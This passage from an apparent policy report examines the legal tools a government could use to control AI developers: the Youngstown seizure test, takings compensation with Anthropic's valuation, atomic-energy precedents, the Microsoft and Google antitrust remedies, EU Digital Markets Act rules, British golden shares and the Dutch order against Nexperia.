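- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The outcome may then depend on events more than on legal theory.
- When the act goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest. He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and Congress cannot take away.

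Justice Jackson classed the steel seizure as an act against the will of Congress, which had set out other ways to handle labor disputes and had rejected a general seizure power when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act. Wilson's takeover of the telephones falls into Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, because a statute authorized it.

The same test would apply if a president seized an AI developer. Without a statute, the order would probably fail quickly, as the steel case took less than two months. The test protects companies from a president acting alone but gives them little protection from Congress, which took only weeks to authorize the telephone takeover in 1918. It also gives officials a reason to stretch an existing statute, such as export-control law, procurement law or the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put government orders first.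 In a dispute over such a measure, courts would decide how much Congress meant to allow, and they have often read national-security statutes broadly.

### What compensation would cost

Even with a statute authorizing a taking, the government would have to meet the Fifth Amendment's requirements of public use and just compensation. Courts read "public use" broadly, and they measure compensation by what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. The property's value to the government does not count, so the government would owe only the market price for a model with great military value. The government can also owe compensation for temporary control. After the government seized coal mines in 1943 to end a strike, the Supreme Court made it cover one small company's operating loss of a little over $2,200.

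Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the stock of the large AI companies. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argued that shares are property like any other, so seizing half a business without payment is a taking, just as seizing half a house would be.

When its public offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, far more than the hundreds of billions one might guess from its revenue.

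The federal government collected $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion in the first eleven months of the 2026 fiscal year (The Fiscal Times, *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). Buying Anthropic alone at its first closing price would have used up more than a third of those receipts. The full-year deficit was about $2 trillion (Revell, *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge*, 2026), so buying the company on credit would have nearly doubled the year's borrowing. At 4 percent interest, the loan would cost $70 billion a year, and the country already spends more on interest than on defence (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, *CBO Estimates $2.0 Trillion Deficit for First 11 Months of FY 2026*, 2026).

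The sum is rough and depends heavily on the date of the taking. At the morning's highest reported valuation, $2.01 trillion, the government would have paid about $260 billion more than at the close. It could recover at least some of the money by later selling the company, provided that its researchers and customers had stayed.

The government might also try to take control without buying the whole company. A bare majority of the shares would cost around $890 billion. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a much cheaper route. A trust holds one special share in Anthropic that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders holds another with 50.1 percent of the votes. Taking only those two shares would give the government control of Anthropic, and because neither has a claim on the company's profits or assets, the government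 might owe far less than the company's market value.

Porcaro concedes that the price would not be zero, since control is worth something, and that a court might distrust such a novel manoeuvre. Ordinary shareholders would sue, arguing that the government had in effect taken their property too. Their case would be harder than it looks, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and its prospectus warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. Their case would be stronger if the government shut the business down or stopped selling its products than if the business carried on much as before. No court has ruled on a seizure like this, so the discount is possible, but no one can budget for it. Still, the cost of compensation, which protects most large companies from nationalization, protects Anthropic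 less than its market value suggests.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who want the state to run AI often cite atomic energy as a precedent. Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, called AI a weapon of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) and objected to leaving it with a few rich owners. The danger may well be comparable, but Congress acted in very different circumstances in 1946.

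The government had paid for the nuclear plants, employed or hired most of the experts and already held the secrets, so Congress had almost no one to compensate when it nationalized the field in 1946. Private investors paid for frontier AI, and one company's costs are now several hundred times what the Manhattan Project spent, before adjusting for inflation. No one in 1946 relied on a commercial nuclear product, but if a government closed the AI companies to outside customers today, it would disrupt a great many businesses that use their models every day.

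The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also worked because atomic bombs required a scarce metal. Making that metal took huge plants that could hardly be hidden, and inspectors could weigh the output. Model weights are harder to control because they are a file, which a thief can copy without removing the original. Developers in China and elsewhere also publish weights that anyone may download, so the United States could own every American AI laboratory and still not control the technology. Even the American atomic monopoly, which was far easier to protect, lasted only four years after Hiroshima.

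Secrecy by default would run into the same trouble. Much of the research behind today's models is already public, and the courts have never properly tested the old rule. In 1979 the Department of Energy obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, and no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

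Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and officials can find and count both. Congress could copy the 1946 prohibition without buying any property, by forbidding anyone to train a model above a certain scale except in a government facility or under licence. Owners would keep their data centres but lose some of the uses for them. If they sued, claiming this was a taking, they would probably lose.

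A nationalized AI project would probably have the same formal structure as Hanford, with the government owning the machines and model weights and today's companies running them under contract. Hanford's contractors could replace an engineer who left because the process was written down and the plant stayed in place. AI researchers would be harder to replace, and many are foreign citizens who might not pass FBI checks like those Congress required in 1946.

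## Microsoft and Google: antitrust in the United States and the European Union

The US government would need an act of Congress and probably a great deal of money to take over an AI developer, but it can bring an antitrust case without either. The Justice Department can sue whenever it believes it can prove an illegal monopoly, and since 1998 it has proved this in court against two technology companies, Microsoft and Google. It asked the courts to break up both companies, but neither has been broken up.

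### From lawsuit to remedy

A monopoly case starts with liability, where the government has to define a market and prove that the company has monopoly power in it and has excluded rivals. If the judge agrees, the court decides on a remedy, often after a second trial. The remedy should end the illegal conduct, take away what the company gained from it and prevent a repeat. Either side can then appeal, and the appeals court may uphold the finding of monopoly but reject the remedy.

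The Justice Department and twenty states sued Microsoft in May 1998, when its Windows operating system ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened this position because programmers could write software that ran inside the browser on any computer, which would have given buyers less reason to choose Windows. Microsoft used its contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape off new machines, and it retaliated against Apple and the chipmaker Intel for supporting rival software.

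Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft in April 2000. In June he ordered it to split into one company for Windows and another for the rest of its software. He had held no hearing on the evidence about remedies and had given interviews to reporters while the case was still open. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it set aside the break-up order and removed Jackson from the case.

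By then George W. Bush had become president, and his Justice Department dropped the demand for a break-up and settled in November 2001. Microsoft agreed to let computer makers promote rival programs and to disclose the technical interfaces that those programs needed. A new judge approved the settlement in 2002, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the last challenge to it in 2004, six years after the lawsuit began. The settlement ran until 2011, more than three years longer than planned, partly because Microsoft was slow to write documentation that rivals could use.

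Microsoft's browser later lost most of its users, first to Firefox and then to Google's Chrome. Supporters of the case argue that Microsoft, while under supervision, did not dare to shut out the young Google. That is plausible, though the web and smartphones would probably have weakened Windows anyway.

The two cases against Google took much longer to reach a remedy.

| Stage | Microsoft | Google search | Google advertising technology |
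|---|---|---|---|
| Government sues | May 1998 | October 2020 | January 2023 |
| Judge finds a violation | April 2000 | August 2024 | April 2025 |
| Judge decides on a remedy | June 2000: break-up | September 2025: conduct rules | September 2026: conduct rules |
| Appeals court rules | June 2001: break-up set aside | No ruling yet | No ruling yet |

### What Google must do under the search judgment

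The search case concerned contracts under which Google paid Apple, phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default on their products. The payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and half of all American searches went through these defaults. Google's share of searches had grown from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the contracts had illegally protected Google's monopolies in search and in the text advertisements next to search results.

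Mehta refused to break up Google and chose conduct remedies that will last six years, as he explained on September 2, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The binding text followed on December 5 in the same court's *Final Judgment* (2025). Google may no longer require phone makers to carry Search, Chrome or its Gemini AI app in order to get the Google Play app store. It may not pay a company to exclude a rival search engine, browser or AI product. It may still pay for default placement, but every such contract must end within a year.

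The government had wanted to ban nearly all of these payments. Its expert estimated that a ban could move 31 percent of searches to competitors, a figure that Mehta found too speculative. He worried more about the companies that receive the money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, testified that losing the payments could put Firefox out of business. Apple would have lost payments that reached about $20 billion in 2022, and Google might have kept most of its traffic without paying for it. Mehta offered to reconsider a ban if competition does not recover.

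Google must also share some of its data, because the contracts had brought it more searches than any rival could match, and it had used those searches to improve its results. Competitors can get, at marginal cost, a list of the web pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. They can also get the user data behind two of the models that rank Google's results. Google can keep its algorithms and its trained language models. For five years, it must also supply competitors with finished search results. A competitor may use these for up to 40 percent of its American queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that the competitor has to build its own search engine.

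To qualify, a company must meet security standards, show each year that it plans to compete with Google, and pose no risk to US national security. The Justice Department and the states decide who qualifies, with advice from a five-member technical committee. Mehta widened the definition to include AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity. The national-security condition could matter to Anthropic, which the Pentagon designated a supply-chain risk a few months later. The judgment does not mention such designations, but officials who wanted to exclude a company could cite one.

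### Why Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome

About 20 percent of American searches go through Google's default setting in Chrome. The government argued that a new owner of Chrome could offer the default to other search engines. Its expert expected a sale to move about 7 percent of the market away from Google.

Mehta applied a test from the 2001 Microsoft ruling, which requires a "clearer indication" that illegal conduct caused the monopoly before a court restructures a company. He found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance, but so had lawful causes, including the quality of its search engine. After two trials, he could not attribute enough of the dominance to the contracts to meet the test.

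Mehta also thought that forcing Google to sell Chrome did not fit the offence. Google had built Chrome itself, and nobody had shown that owning it was illegal. More than 80 percent of Chrome's users live outside the United States, but the case concerned only the American market. Chrome also depends on Google's data centres, security systems and engineers, so he expected a buyer to get a worse product. The Bell System's local telephone companies, by contrast, had their own staff, customers and equipment before the 1984 break-up. Frontier AI developers look more like Google in this respect, because their products usually run on the same few models and computers.

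Mehta also rejected a plan to make Google sell its Android phone system if competition had not improved after five years. The government's own expert had said the plan "seemed to go too far".

Reactions to the judgment depend on what people expect a remedy to do. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the judges found Google had broken the law but left it with its competitive weapons. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed briefs supporting the government. Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thought Mehta was right to refuse a break-up and had mostly fitted the remedy to the offence. Vaheesan's case would be stronger if Google's share barely moved under the new rules. Mehta noted in 2025 that, as far as he knew, Microsoft's Bing had gained no market share after adding AI to its search.

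### How generative AI changed the case

ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued Google in 2020. No witness at the first trial, in 2023, described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in 2025 did. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Asked who could compete with Google for the default position, he named companies like OpenAI and Perplexity.

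Google objected that AI products had played no part in its offence. Mehta again relied on the Microsoft case, in which the court in 2002 had made Microsoft disclose information to makers of server software, a newer threat to Windows that the original case had not covered. Mehta extended the rules to chatbots because they do some of the same work as search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to AI.

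Google then asked for looser limits on Gemini than on Search. Its draft would have let it withhold Google Maps from phone makers that did not also distribute Gemini. Google's lawyers argued that the company had no market power in AI. In December Mehta issued another opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), holding that a remedy can cover products in which the company has no monopoly if it prevents the same kind of conduct. He also applied the judgment to Google DeepMind, a separate subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when it works on the products concerned.

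Yet AI also persuaded Mehta to be cautious. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into companies that could challenge Google, and he did not want to handicap Google while the outcome was still uncertain. He wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". The government had also asked him to make Google give notice before it bought into or formed a partnership with any company controlling a generative AI product, even when the deal was too small for the ordinary merger rules. He refused because the request was unrelated to Google's offence.

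### The appeals and the advertising case

Both sides have appealed the search ruling. Google argued in its October 2026 brief that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The federal government wants the D.C. Circuit to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that unless the court bans Google from paying to be the default search engine, it can "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

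The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even on that schedule, the court is unlikely to rule before 2027. The two sides are still arguing before Mehta about how to carry out his judgment. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* describes Google's complaint that enforcers want more than he ordered.

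The other case, in Virginia, concerns the software that places advertisements on websites. Google runs an ad auction, called AdX, and the program publishers use to offer their advertising space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both (Montoya 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*). On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused, ordered Google to change its conduct instead, and gave the parties 30 days to prepare a final judgment (Rijo 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The department called the remedy substantial but left open an appeal (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

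The case for a forced sale was stronger for the two ad products than for Chrome, because Google's ownership of both ad products was central to the offence. Brinkema's refusal to order a sale suggests that American judges will be reluctant to break up a technology company even when the proposed sale closely matches the offence.

### Europe: fines first, then rules in advance

The European Commission decides competition cases itself and can impose fines without first persuading a judge. Between 2004 and 2013 it fined Microsoft more than €2 billion, mostly for disobeying earlier orders and breaking promises. From 2017 to 2025 it fined Google about €11 billion in four cases, although the EU courts cancelled one of these fines, for €1.49 billion, and reduced another.

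The European Commission's fines on Google came late and were small relative to its parent company's profit of about $100 billion in 2024. The Commission opened its case on Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010 and imposed a fine in 2017, and the last appeal ended in 2024. In its advertising case, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in 2025 and took the preliminary view that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Brinkema later declined to break up Google in the US advertising case.

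Delays like these led the EU to adopt the Digital Markets Act in 2022. *Explaining Digital Markets Act* (Rijo, 2026) describes its approach as binding rules set in advance for a few very large companies. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if businesses depend on one of its services, such as a search engine or an operating system, to reach customers. It normally decides this by size. The company needs at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, and the service needs 45 million monthly users in the EU and 10,000 business users a year. A gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of duties, even if no one has proved that it abused its position. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover for a breach and up to 20 percent for repeat offences, and it can order the sale of a business after systematic violations.

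In July 2026 the Commission applied these duties to AI. The European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes two binding decisions. One gives rival AI assistants access to Android functions that Google had largely kept for Gemini, so users will be able to wake another company's assistant by voice and have it book a taxi through an app. The other makes chatbots with search functions eligible for Google's search data once Google has anonymized it. Google must begin sharing the data in January 2027, and the Android changes reach users from July.

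Mehta's judgment and the Commission's decision will both give AI companies some of Google's search data. Mehta's judgment took five years and two trials. The Commission's proceedings took less than six months, and it never had to show that Google had broken the law. But Google's duty to share data had applied since March 2024, and the Commission acknowledged that Google's offer had so far been ineffective. Even when rules are set in advance, a company has time to dispute what they mean.

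The effect of the Android decision is also uncertain. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission softened its draft by moving five functions behind a certification scheme that Google runs. Google, whose own assistant competes with the others, would then have a say in which of them get access. Some such control is hard to avoid, since an assistant that can act inside other apps could do real damage to a user's phone or bank account.

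On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, the first cloud services designated under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the companies' large investments in AI as one reason for their strong position. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, signalled more investigations of AI and cloud services, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). The designations affect OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly, because both train or run models on rented cloud computers.

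### What competition authorities have found about AI companies

American and British authorities have examined AI developers' deals, mainly those with cloud companies. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's power to demand internal documents. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in exchange for shares of revenue or profits and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to limit what the developer did. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

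The staff saw several risks. Other developers might find it harder to get chips and engineers, the partners might find it expensive to switch suppliers, and the cloud companies would see confidential technical information about the models. The staff did not find that any of the deals broke the law.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year deciding whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI counted as a merger. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had never gained control, so the authority had no power to investigate under merger law. It stressed that this did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. In 2024 the authority had found that it could not investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic either. It treated Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff as a merger,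 but cleared it because Inflection, a small AI developer, was a weak competitor.

These authorities were applying tests designed for acquisitions. A cloud company can gain much of the benefit of owning another company through investment and supply contracts without crossing the legal threshold.

The cases closest to frontier models depend on a company's position in an older market. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was using WhatsApp, its messaging service, to shut out rival AI assistants, and in February 2026 it told Meta it intended to order a temporary stop. The Commission also began to examine whether Google uses publishers' articles in its AI products on unfair terms. Judge Mehta had declined to address that problem because it was outside his case. In the United States, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over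 an agreement that put ChatGPT on the iPhone, and a federal judge in Texas allowed the case to proceed. All three disputes concern access to users or content, and none depends on how capable a model is.

### Can antitrust reach a company whose power is its capability?

The US Supreme Court's standard definition of illegal monopoly, which Judge Mehta applied to Google, excludes growth that comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". An AI developer whose better research produced models that no rival could match would therefore have a good defence. The government would need to show that the company had also shut out competitors, for example by signing exclusive contracts for chips or punishing customers who used another model.

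Antitrust law is even harder to apply to a capability that a company does not sell. Suppose a developer has a model that can find flaws in the world's encryption and keeps it inside the laboratory. Without customers for that model, it has no market share, which is the usual starting point for a monopoly case. A court could order the company to share the model only by imposing a duty to deal with rivals, which American judges rarely do. The Digital Markets Act would not help either, since an unreleased model has no users to count.

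Another weakness of antitrust cases is that they are slow. A new kind of competitor appeared in the five years between the lawsuit against Google and the remedy. Frontier developers now replace their best models within months. Chinese regulators fined Alibaba about four months after announcing their investigation, but they did not have to prove their case to an independent court first.

Antitrust is more useful against companies that control what AI developers need. The Google judgment stops one AI developer from buying exclusive placement on phones, and the European decisions open Android to that developer's rivals. Merger review can prevent a cloud company from buying an AI laboratory outright. These measures affect how many companies can compete at the frontier, which may help or harm safety, but each company still decides what to train and when to release it.

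## European golden shares and the Dutch order against Nexperia

Competition authorities can change how a company trades and sometimes what it owns, but they have no general power to stop its owners from selling it to foreign buyers or moving its technology abroad. When Britain privatized its state companies in the 1980s, it kept a veto over such decisions by attaching special rights to a single share. The Netherlands had no such share in the chipmaker Nexperia when it came under Chinese ownership, and in 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law instead.

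### How the British shares worked

Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to sell state companies to the public without letting a foreign rival buy them soon afterwards. When it sold Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials for medicine and industry, in 1982, it kept one special share with a face value of one pound. Under the company's articles of association, the rules by which it governed itself, certain articles could not be changed without the written consent of the minister who held that share. Later privatizations used the same device.

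The most common protected article barred any single shareholder, British or foreign, from holding more than 15 percent of the votes. Others required the government's consent before the company sold a large part of its business or wound itself up. At Britoil, a North Sea oil producer, the government's share could outvote all the others together if a bidder tried to take control of the board. Some of the rights had an expiry date, such as the end of 1990 for the car maker Jaguar.

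The British government set no expiry date for its golden shares in Rolls-Royce, which makes military aircraft engines and the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, or in the arms manufacturer now called BAE Systems. At first, foreign shareholders together could own no more than 15 percent of either company. The government raised that ceiling in stages to 49.5 percent and dropped it in 2002, after pressure from the European Commission. It kept a limit of 15 percent on any one foreign holder, and the directors can make an investor who exceeds it sell the surplus. BAE's articles of association have also required a British chief executive and a majority of British directors.

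British ministers seldom used their golden shares to block anything. When BP bid for Britoil in late 1987, the Treasury threatened to use its share, then let the purchase go ahead in return for promises about Britoil's Scottish business. In 1989 the government gave up its rights in Jaguar more than a year early, and Ford bought the company for £1.6 billion. In 1996 ministers said they would keep their share in the electricity generator National Power, which ended an American company's plan to buy it.

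The experience of the regional electricity companies suggests that golden shares mattered even though there were so few vetoes. The government's shares in all twelve companies expired in March 1995. Within little more than two years other companies had bought eleven of the twelve, and seven of the buyers were American. The threat of a veto had apparently kept bidders away. The British government had no golden share in BP. When the Kuwait Investment Office, an arm of the Kuwaiti state, bought more than a fifth of BP's shares in 1987 and 1988, the government had to use merger law to make Kuwait cut its stake to 9.9 percent.

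The United States took a veto share of this kind in U.S. Steel in 2025. Chinese golden shares in technology companies usually include a board seat as well.

### The European Court's test

On June 4, 2002, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on special rights that Portugal, France and Belgium had kept in privatized companies. It held that such rights can break the treaty rule on the free movement of capital even if they apply equally to domestic and foreign buyers, because people will hesitate to buy into a company if a minister can stop them from running it. The rule also covers investors from outside the EU.

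A government can still defend such a right if the right meets several conditions. It must serve public security or another overriding public interest, and economic aims such as strengthening national industry do not count. It must not discriminate against investors from other member states. It must be suited to its purpose and go no further than necessary. Its criteria must be precise enough for investors to know in advance when the state will step in, and investors must be able to challenge the decision in court.

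Portugal's defense failed because the government justified its laws largely as economic policy. The laws limited foreign holdings in some privatized companies and required the finance minister's approval before anyone bought more than 10 percent of others, including banks and insurers.

France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine was meant to protect the country's oil supply in a crisis, which the Court accepted as a matter of public security. But investors needed a minister's approval each time their holding passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and the decree set no criteria for refusal. The minister could also block the sale of Elf's holdings in four subsidiaries, two of them in Africa, again without set criteria. The Court found that this discretion went well beyond what protecting the oil supply required.

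Belgium held golden shares in its gas pipeline company and its main gas supplier for much the same purpose as France, but nobody needed permission to buy shares in either company. The companies had to notify the minister before selling strategic assets such as pipelines or changing their use, and the minister then had 21 days to object. Government representatives on the boards could also challenge decisions that went against national energy policy, again with short deadlines. The minister had to give formal reasons, which a court could review. The Court of Justice upheld the scheme because it covered a few named decisions and left the companies free to act unless the state objected in time.

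In 2003 the Court rejected the British government's golden share in BAA, the owner of London's main airports, which capped each shareholder's stake at 15 percent and gave ministers a say over the sale of an airport. Britain had argued that these were ordinary company rules which investors accepted when they bought shares. The judges replied that the state itself had created the rules. The government gave up the share, and three years later a Spanish-led group bought BAA.

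In its Volkswagen ruling of October 2007, the Court applied the same reasoning to rights that did not depend on a golden share. A 1960 German law limited each Volkswagen shareholder to 20 percent of the votes and required more than 80 percent for major decisions, compared with 75 percent at ordinary German companies. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent, so it could block those decisions alone. The federal government and Lower Saxony could also each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany said the law protected workers and small shareholders, but the Court was not persuaded that either aim required these powers. Germany repealed the voting limit and the appointment rights but kept the 80 percent rule, which the Court let stand in 2013, so Lower Saxony still has its veto.

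No judgment has yet applied the test to an AI developer. A European government that claimed the power to approve or block the release of every new model, without publishing its criteria, would be in France's position. A right to object within three weeks to the transfer of model weights abroad, giving reasons that a court could review, would be more like Belgium's. The government would still have to show that it feared a security threat and was not just trying to keep a valuable industry at home.

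### How Nexperia came to worry the Dutch government

Nexperia grew out of the electronics company Philips and makes simple, cheap chips by the billion. The chips control systems such as headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension*. Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test them. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan in southern China, the head of its Chinese unit told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

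Chinese investors bought Nexperia in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, acquired a majority in 2019. Before the Dutch acted, Britain made Nexperia sell a chip factory in Wales, and Germany excluded the company from subsidies. From late 2023 Nexperia and the Dutch economics ministry discussed voluntary ways to ease security concerns, according to the timeline that the minister, Vincent Karremans, sent to parliament (Karremans (2025), in *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*).

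The United States had put Wingtech on its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and was preparing to extend the restriction to subsidiaries in which a listed company owned half or more. Dutch court papers show that American officials warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang Xuezheng, its chief executive and Wingtech's founder, stayed in his post (Dutch News, *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June*, 2025).

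On September 18 the ministry received the first reports that money, technology and intellectual property were moving from Nexperia to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. Karremans said there were also advanced plans to close or shrink the European factories and laboratories once enough had been transferred. Zhang and Wingtech deny the accusation of mismanagement, and no court has yet made a final ruling on it.

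### An order and a lawsuit in three days

On September 30, 2025, Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The law dates from 1952, and no minister had used it since that year. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European business. It would last at most a year, and production could continue as normal. Karremans consulted the prime minister and a few other ministers but needed no approval from a judge or parliament. Nexperia and its owner could only object afterwards.

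Karremans told parliament that he had neither taken instructions from another country nor consulted one (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025)). His own timeline dates the decision in principle to September 25, four days before Washington published its rule on subsidiaries, which supports his account of the immediate trigger. But Nexperia had faced the American threat for months, and it may have prompted Zhang's conduct as well as the minister's. The court that later examined the company found indications that Zhang had changed its strategy, without consulting colleagues, because he expected sanctions.

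The day after the order, several Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. On October 2 the judges provisionally suspended Zhang and took away the shareholder's decision-making power. After a hearing on October 6 and 7, they confirmed the suspension, appointed an outside director with a deciding vote, and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

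Many newspapers wrote that the Dutch state had seized Nexperia. The government denied this and said it had neither suspended Zhang nor moved the shares (Dutch government, 2025). That is accurate, though the state did join the court case to explain its order. The minister had a veto, but the court took day-to-day control away from the owner. Wingtech still owned the company through a subsidiary, Yuching Holding, and kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings. Wingtech complained that the first rulings came in a single day, before the judges had heard its side, and appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November, as Just Auto reported.

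### China's response and the shortage of chips

On October 4, four days after the order and two after Zhang's suspension, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Deliveries to foreign customers needed a licence, and nobody knew how long getting one would take. The Dutch order became public only on October 12, after a leak.

Car makers use these chips in large numbers and normally keep few in stock. They could not quickly switch suppliers, because manufacturers test and approve each part for each vehicle. Honda halted a plant in Mexico in late October and cut production in the United States and Canada. Karremans acknowledged in November that some companies' production lines had stopped (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*, 2025).

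In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Karremans said he had considered various scenarios beforehand and designed the order so that it would not affect normal production or exports. But he had no authority over Chinese customs, which most of the finished chips had to clear.

The dispute also split the company. In late October Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. The Chinese managers refused to take orders from the Netherlands. Even if the Chinese government had then lifted every restriction, customers would still have lacked chips, because one half of Nexperia had the wafers and the other had the largest packaging plant.

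The export ban eased through a deal that did not include the Dutch. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* links the ban's end to a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. On November 1 the White House announced that shipments from the Chinese plants would resume, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year.

Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. He called this a constructive step in response to China's granting of export permits, and said that the company showed no sign of continuing the transfers and that the court's measures remained in force. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. Some reports said the suspension returned Nexperia to its owner, Wingtech, but Wingtech still did not have control. Dow Jones corrected one such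 report, *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025). *Wingtech demands reinstated control of Nexperia* (Saha, 2025) reports that Wingtech and the Chinese government then called for the court's ruling to be lifted too.

### The dispute in 2026

On February 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of Nexperia. The judges found that the company had handled a conflict of interest carelessly, departed from agreements with the ministry, and restricted the powers of European managers. The suspension and the transfer of the shares remained in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the transfer was temporary and that Yuching Holding still owned the shares. It also states that the minister's order played no part in the ruling, so the ruling did not settle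 whether he had been right to act.

By the summer Nexperia was splitting into two businesses. *One Nexperia, two supply chains* (Li, 2026) reported that the Chinese unit was separating from the European factories and finding other sources of wafers. The Dutch side was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. In July, after months of short supply, it could again offer customers more chips each week, according to *Nexperia fährt Chip-Produktion wieder hoch* (2026). That month the Chinese commerce ministry said both governments wanted to help the companies settle the matter through talks (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*).

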